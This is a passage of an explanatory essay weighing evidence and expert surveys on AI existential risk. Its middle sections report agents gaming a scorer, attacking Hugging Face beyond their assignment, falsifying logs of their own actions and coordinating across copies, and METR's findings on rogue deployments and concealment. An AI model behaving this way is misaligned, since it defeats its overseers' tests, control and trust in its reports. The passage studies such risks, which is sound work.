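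His fuller models include this kind of diminishing value, a preference for earlier benefits, and the quality of the extra years. In these models, safety research can also reduce the danger over time, which gives a reason to wait even if success would be worth a large risk. For many of the parameter values he tries, the best plan is to move quickly until the technology is nearly ready, then pause briefly before using it fully. He warns that a badly managed pause could do more harm than good.

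The mathematician Olle Haggstrom considers Bostrom's paper an argument for speeding up AI, a position he calls abhorrent in the present circumstances. At 58, Haggstrom would be among those with the most to lose from a long delay, but he worries that AI will kill him before he reaches 65.

The surgery comparison works for individuals, whose condition is certainly fatal, but humanity as a whole could wait a century for a safer operation because children replace their parents. About 60 million people die each year, so a delay of 50 years would mean about three billion deaths that superintelligence might have prevented. But if 500 trillion people would otherwise be born over the next ten million years, as Sagan calculated, then reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save an expected five trillion lives. Someone who counts those future people would accept a long delay for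 a small gain in safety. In a foreword to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says he left out this impersonal perspective and other important factors that an overall judgement would have to include.

Even a person who cared only about the living might hesitate over outcomes worse than death. Patients who consider risky surgery sometimes fear a life of pain more than they fear dying on the table. Let *q* be the chance of success and *s* the chance of 1,400 years so miserable that each counts as much against life as a good year counts for it. Building superintelligence then improves a person's prospects only if

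(*q* − *s*) × 1,400 > 40

If *s* were 10 per cent, *q* would have to be about 13 per cent instead of 3. That is still low, but the required *q* would rise quickly for anyone who thought a year of agony outweighed a year of ordinary happiness. If each miserable year counted ten times as much as a happy one, no chance of success would be high enough.

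## Where the views part, and the evidence on each point

People who expect AI to kill everyone and people who expect it to be fairly harmless usually agree on what today's systems do and on whether human extinction would be bad. They disagree mostly about what will happen next. Koçak and colleagues found this pattern in the Lex Fridman interviews, where most of the optimists' conclusions about existential risk contradicted the pessimists'.

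### What the podcast guests disagreed about

Koçak and colleagues used 493 episodes, released from April 2018 to March 2026. Two language models, DeepSeek and Claude, separately broke each guest's remarks about AI into conclusions and the premises behind them. GPT-4.1 then checked both versions against the source and wrote a final one. The models labelled every premise as a current fact, a forecast, a claim about causes, a definition or a value judgement. They then compared 9,182 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk, looking for premises that could not both be true. Koçak and colleagues separately counted the "root" clashes, which did not follow from any other clash.

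| Kind of premise | Share of all premises | Share of root clashes |
|---|---|---|
| Claims about causes | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Current facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Value judgements | 16.6% | 11.1% |

The two columns would match if guests had clashed equally often over every kind of premise. Compared with that baseline, they clashed about half as often over current facts and more than twice as often over forecasts.

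The disagreement between LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy is typical. Both treat extinction as unacceptable. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and he expects many good AI systems to contain the bad ones. Yampolskiy thinks that nobody can guarantee control of a system that keeps modifying itself, and that extinction leaves no second chance.

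The models had to supply at least one unstated premise for 76 per cent of the guests' conclusions. Two people checked 200 of the reconstructed arguments and had no reservations about 196, but they did not check how the models matched one guest's argument against another's. The pattern probably wouldn't hold for successionism, since Richard Sutton and Stuart Russell could agree on every forecast and still disagree about whether to welcome AI successors.

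Among people who do want humanity to survive, much of the disagreement comes down to four questions:

- Do AI systems pursue goals their makers did not intend?
- Does training leave them with some lasting concern for people?
- Can machines maintain themselves without human labour?
- Would several powerful AI systems coordinate, or race one another?

### Goals their makers did not intend

The most detailed evidence on unintended goals comes from an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is based on six days at OpenAI, where two METR staff members and Ryan Greenblatt studied about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning. OpenAI had given tens of thousands of agents a test of hacking skill and meant each to work alone. Mistakes in the test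 made some of the tasks impossible. The agents given these tasks usually led the search for ways to cheat, and in the process they discovered one another. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack.

Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the right answer to any task, but they wrongly expected the automatic scorer to reject answers obtained by cheating. Hundreds of them therefore spent days trying to fool or tamper with it, and most of those that attacked Hugging Face did so to learn how the scorer worked, not to get the answers. In about 7 per cent of the records, agents had falsified part of the log of their own actions, though only in small trials.

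OpenAI wanted the agents to solve the tasks within limits. Instead, they pursued a passing score, and some joined the attack after noting in their reasoning that it was outside their assignment. MIRI describes this kind of gap between what developers want and what training produces, but the gap here is fairly narrow because OpenAI did want the agents to pass. The agents may have had the wrong goal, or a reasonable goal and too little restraint in pursuing it, and either would produce the same behaviour in this test.

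The incident gives some support to Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis. Agents with many different tasks sought the same things, including information, login credentials and shared infrastructure. But they sought them for a test that would be over in days. Some agents ended their own runs early so that others could learn from the result, which is hard to reconcile with a strong drive to keep existing. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, his summary for Redwood Research, Greenblatt (2026) adds that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

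Before the incident, METR's *Progress Report* (2026) had described agents that, when given hard tasks, routinely overstepped their limits or deceived someone to finish, or appear to finish. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had done something egregious to gain long-term power. The July records fit this description. They are good evidence that agents can be persistent and can ignore limits, but weak evidence about whether agents want power, because power beyond the test would have done little to help them pass it. MIRI argues that a more capable agent with a larger task would have a use for that power.

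METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against a user's intentions. The cases come from METR's own tests, private reports by companies, and public documents such as system cards, in which developers describe a new model's abilities and faults. In 25 cases the agent both overstepped its limits and tried to conceal something, and in five it took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence. The list can't show how often agents misbehave, and it would not include a successful cover-up.

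METR also assessed what agents could do inside the companies that build them. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models. METR concluded that these agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It judged that they could not have kept the deployment running through a serious attempt to shut it down, but it expected this to become much more plausible within months.

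These investigations depended on the companies' cooperation. A company could have withdrawn from the February exercise without any public notice, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the July report. METR sometimes omitted unflattering claims that it could not firmly support and that mattered little to its conclusions. The investigators also had too much material to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

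To settle the question, researchers would have to find out what causes such conduct. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to check whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the same agents would have done worse in other circumstances. If agents learned to cheat because developers kept rewarding them on broken tasks, better tasks might fix much of the problem. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) are pessimistic in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* because models still cheat and lie despite their developers' best efforts. Their case would be much stronger if agents began gathering resources they did not need for any assigned task and retraining only taught them to hide it.

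### A lasting concern for people

Christiano and Greenblatt think AI might well care slightly about people, while Yudkowsky and Soares think it almost certainly would not. There is very little direct evidence either way. In the LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a reader asked for the name of an agent so that people could honour it. The agent had noticed that another was probably spreading harmful files, called this malicious, and refused to take part.

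So at least one agent had something that worked like a scruple while hundreds of others joined the attack. This doesn't show that such scruples are common. About 500 agents used the message board without joining the attack, but they should not all count as having refused, because nearly all the agents on the board at the height of the attack were taking part.

The agents were more generous to one another than to people. Several risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group. Probably no one at OpenAI set out to train this, so it could be the lucky accident that Christiano hopes for. But these agents were helping their own kind, as Hendrycks's use of Hamilton's rule would predict, and an agent with an impossible task loses very little by failing it.

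Neither example reveals much about the amount of concern that matters in the dispute. For people to survive, an AI might have to give up only a billionth of its resources. A preference that weak would make no visible difference in a hacking test, where almost any wish to pass would outweigh it. Researchers would need to give models choices in which sparing people takes almost nothing from them, and the models would have to believe that the choice was real. If a model spared people in all of 3,000 such trials, researchers could be 95 per cent confident that it would fail less than once in a thousand times under the same conditions, since

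0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

They would then have to repeat the trials on later models, especially models trained hard on tasks where kindness is a handicap. Christiano's view would gain support if the kindness lasted over several generations of models, and Soares's would if it faded. Even a good result would not settle Habryka's worry that a superintelligence might reason its way to abandoning kindness as people understand it.

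### Machines without human labour

Richards and Stock think AI will need people for a long time, whereas Critch expects companies to remove that need one industry at a time. RAND counted the ability to run without human maintenance among its conditions for extinction, and machines are still far from having that ability.

The International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.7 million industrial robots at work in 2024, roughly one for every 800 human workers. Most weld, lift or move parts at fixed stations that people have set up for them. The number had doubled in six or seven years. At that rate, robots would equal today's human workers in number in about 60 years, but with yearly doubling it would take less than ten. A machine economy could also run with fewer robots than that, because robots can work at night and an economy without people would not need hairdressers or schoolteachers.

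Robots already build other robots at a plant owned by the Japanese company Fanuc. The plant can run unattended for up to 30 days, but people bring the parts, supply the electricity and do the larger repairs.

Chips would be harder to replace than robots. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about nine-tenths of the most advanced chips. It prints them with machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. Each machine has around 100,000 parts from a long chain of specialist suppliers. Much of what these firms know is practical skill that nobody has fully written down, so an AI could not learn it all by reading.

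An AI that lost its human workers today would not stop everywhere at once. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, a chip or its memory failed 220 times in 54 days, a rate of about 9 per cent a year. Many such faults can be cleared by a restart, but suppose that every one was permanent and nobody replaced anything. The share of chips still working after *t* years would be

e^(−0.09*t*)

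Half would be left after nearly eight years and a sixth after twenty. The electricity would fail much sooner, because power stations need operators and most need regular deliveries of fuel. A data centre with its own solar panels might run until its batteries and power electronics wore out, typically after ten to fifteen years.

An AI could therefore get rid of people before machines were fully self-sufficient, if it had enough robots and spare parts to make them so in the years that remained, but this would be very risky. According to METR, current agents can complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks, as long as progress is easy to check, but they do much worse at tasks that require strategic judgement. Progress in learning to run a chip factory is hard to check, since a mistake may show up only weeks later in a ruined batch.

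A convincing test of whether AI can do without people would be a site where robots mined, refined, built and repaired everything they used for a year, with no people and no deliveries. Long before that, researchers could track how many hours of human maintenance each data centre and chip plant needs. If that number fell sharply over a few years, it would be hard to argue that AI will keep needing people.

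### Coordination or a race

AI systems could take over more easily if they cooperated. Christiano and Greenblatt worry more about a race that wrecks the human habitat, while LeCun hopes good systems will restrain bad ones.

The July incident weighs against LeCun's view. The agents were in separate compartments with different tasks, yet they organised themselves within days. One agent sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Of 30 agents METR picked at random, nine had at some point received work that traced back to that agent. The agents also developed conventions for pausing, vetoing or stopping a piece of work. They had probably had some practice, since OpenAI has said agents were using unapproved message boards in training from May.

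But cooperation was unusually easy here. Most of the activity came from copies of a single internal model, and Greenblatt estimated that the other main model, GPT-5.6 Sol, accounted for roughly 5 per cent. All the agents were trying to pass the same test, and an agent that found a useful trick could share it without losing anything. Land, chips and energy are different, because what one AI uses another cannot. The incident therefore shows that near-copies will share information, but it does not show that AIs with conflicting goals could agree on how to divide such resources.

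Researchers could study this by giving models from rival companies conflicting goals in a simulated economy with limited resources. In a useful version, each model could protect bystanders by pausing but would fall behind if the others carried on. If the models regularly made and kept agreements to pause, Greenblatt's fear of a race would look less serious, although the same skill would help them cooperate against people.

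### What the AI Impacts surveys asked

The most widely quoted estimates of existential risk from AI come from AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed published AI researchers since 2016. In 2023 it asked them, without setting a deadline, how likely it was that future advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Of the 2,778 participants, 1,321 answered this question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent.

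AI Impacts published its next survey in September 2026 but collected the answers in December 2024, before most of the events that people now cite. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) gives the details. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at leading venues in 2023. About 10 per cent replied, and 1,580 respondents remained after it removed people invited by mistake. On the same question, the median answer was now 10 per cent and the mean 18.3 per cent.

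The median doubled in about a year, but the mean rose by only about two percentage points, which is a better guide to how much opinion changed. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a few different answers can move the median a lot. When AI Impacts pooled three versions of the question, 51 per cent of respondents gave at least 10 per cent. If two people in every hundred had said 5 instead of 10, the pooled median would have been below 10.

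Researchers also disagree widely. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania notes that a quarter of the respondents gave 1 per cent or less and a quarter gave 25 per cent or more, and he concludes that the field cannot agree on anything.

The event in the question is broader than extinction. For any one person,

P(extinction or disempowerment) = P(extinction) + P(disempowerment without extinction)

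Someone who puts the chance of these bad futures at 10 per cent may think that extinction accounts for all of that figure or hardly any of it. If every such future began with an AI takeover, the chance of extinction would be 2.5 per cent on Greenblatt's estimate that about a quarter of takeovers leave no survivors, and nearly 10 per cent on MIRI's view. The survey therefore can't help decide between the two views.

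People who repeat the figures often lose the distinction between extinction and broader outcomes. Scher and colleagues write that many experts see around a 10 per cent chance of AI "causing human extinction", and cite the AI Impacts survey among their sources. Elsewhere they report more exactly that 38 per cent of respondents in 2023 gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)" outcome. That question asked people to assume that AI would outperform humans at every task, so the answers are conditional on that happening. Scher and colleagues quote two other figures, which also cover broader events. Bengio's 20 per cent is for a catastrophic outcome, and the 10 to 25 per cent from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is for something going badly wrong "on the scale of human civilization".

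Headlines also conflate loss of control with extinction. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that Christiano now sees "meaningful risk" of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". But Christiano has argued for years that people might survive such a loss.

### Wording and selection

Small changes in a survey question can have large effects on the answers. In 2023, AI Impacts asked some people how likely it was that humans would fail to control AI and that this would cause extinction or disempowerment. Their median answer was 10 per cent. Other people were asked about AI causing extinction or disempowerment in any way, and their median answer was 5 per cent. The groups' answers are inconsistent, because an outcome cannot be less likely than one of the ways it could happen, but no individual was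 inconsistent, since each person answered only one version.

Forecasts of AI progress have the same problem. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a gap of about 69 years between when researchers expected machines to be able to do every task better than people and when they expected all jobs to be automated. In the newer survey, the dates were 2042 and 2098. The two questions differ somewhat in meaning, but not enough to explain a gap of half a century.

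Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* presents the objection that asking about extinction promotes the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence. That may be true, but a quarter of respondents to the latest survey still put the chance of extinction at 1 per cent or less.

The choice of respondents matters at least as much. When the organisers of a public event on AI risk at Harvard asked their audience a slightly altered version of the AI Impacts question, the median answer before the event was between 40 and 60 per cent. The audience had chosen to attend, and the organisers' version was about "unimpeded" AI development. The AI Impacts survey probably under-represents employees of the leading companies, because those companies publish less than they used to.

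SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes videos of twelve current and former AI lab employees, made by the non-profit Palisade Research. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared humanity's chance of extinction to a coin toss, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10 per cent or more. Palisade admits that it found the participants through its own contacts and that mostly people with something to say agreed to take part, so the interviews are not a substitute for a representative survey.

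The 50 Nordic researchers polled by the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet disagreed widely about the risk of extinction, or a comparable permanent loss of control over the future, before 2050. According to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, three mathematics professors at Chalmers University in Gothenburg put the risk at 60 to 80 per cent. Others considered the evidence for such a catastrophe very weak, and some thought too little was known to give any number.

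### Ten per cent within a decade

Evan Hubinger puts the chance of everyone dying within a decade at more than 10 per cent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Hinton only agreed that 10 per cent sounded reasonable, in a remark to the BBC that International Business Times dates to the same week. Hubinger's figure was already in the news, so these should probably not count as independent estimates.

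The deadline makes Hubinger's figure much more alarming than the same number in the AI Impacts survey. If the risk were 10 per cent in every decade, the chance of extinction by 2100 would be

1 − 0.9^7.4 ≈ 54%

Hubinger doesn't have to believe this, because he may think that most of the danger comes while people are first building superintelligence. But his estimate requires fast progress. Suppose there is a one-in-three chance (an invented figure) that superintelligence arrives by 2036, and that only superintelligence could kill everyone. For his estimate to hold, superintelligence would need to have at least a 30 per cent chance of killing everyone within the decade if it arrived.

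Other studies cover much smaller disasters. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) collected 272 experts' judgements on 24 kinds of AI risk over five years, including a scenario in which nobody takes further measures against these risks. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports that the experts gave a 10 per cent chance of catastrophic harm, defined as more than a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses. A million people are about one in 8,200 of those alive, and financial losses alone could meet the definition. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about AI killing at least 10 per cent of the world's population, according to Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*. A death toll of 10 per cent would leave more than seven billion people alive.

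The institute had asked about extinction itself in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The 169 participants included 89 superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, and 80 experts. They spent several months making forecasts and trying to persuade one another. For the tournament, extinction meant that fewer than 5,000 people remained.

| Who answered | Event | Time span | Estimate |
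|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | None given | Median 5% |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | None given | Median 10% |
| AI experts in the 2022 tournament | AI causes extinction | By 2100 | Median 3% |
| Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament | AI causes extinction | By 2100 | Median 0.38% |
| 272 experts, 2026 | Over a million deaths or $100 billion in losses | Five years | 10% |
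| Hubinger, 2026 | Human extinction | Ten years | Over 10% |

The AI experts in the tournament put the chance of extinction from AI about eight times as high as the superforecasters did. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolve within a year or two, and they may not be good at questions about 2100. AI experts know more about the technology, but people who worry about AI may be more likely to become experts on its dangers. Both groups answered before ChatGPT came out.

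### Forecasters who tried to agree

Months of discussion in the tournament had hardly narrowed the gap, so the institute ran a follow-up in 2023 to find out why. It brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics for eight weeks, and asked them to estimate the chance by 2100 of an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. At the end, the typical worried participant still put the chance at about 20 per cent and the typical sceptic at about 0.1 per cent.

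Both groups could explain the other side's arguments, so they had not simply misunderstood each other. They also agreed more about the distant future. Asked how likely extinction or another very bad outcome was within the next thousand years, the worried group said about 40 per cent and the sceptics about 30. Much of their disagreement was therefore about how soon AI would transform the world, as it is between Narayanan and Hubinger. Koçak and colleagues cite this project to support their finding that people on the two sides differ more over causes and forecasts than over morality.

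The participants also looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. The one they expected to narrow their disagreement most was a finding by METR, or a similar group, that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They estimated that this would close only about a twentieth of the gap. METR came partway to such a finding in 2026, when it judged that agents could plausibly start a rogue deployment but not protect it. If the forecasters predicted their own reactions correctly, resolving most of the disagreement would require evidence about what AI does after it can no longer be shut down.
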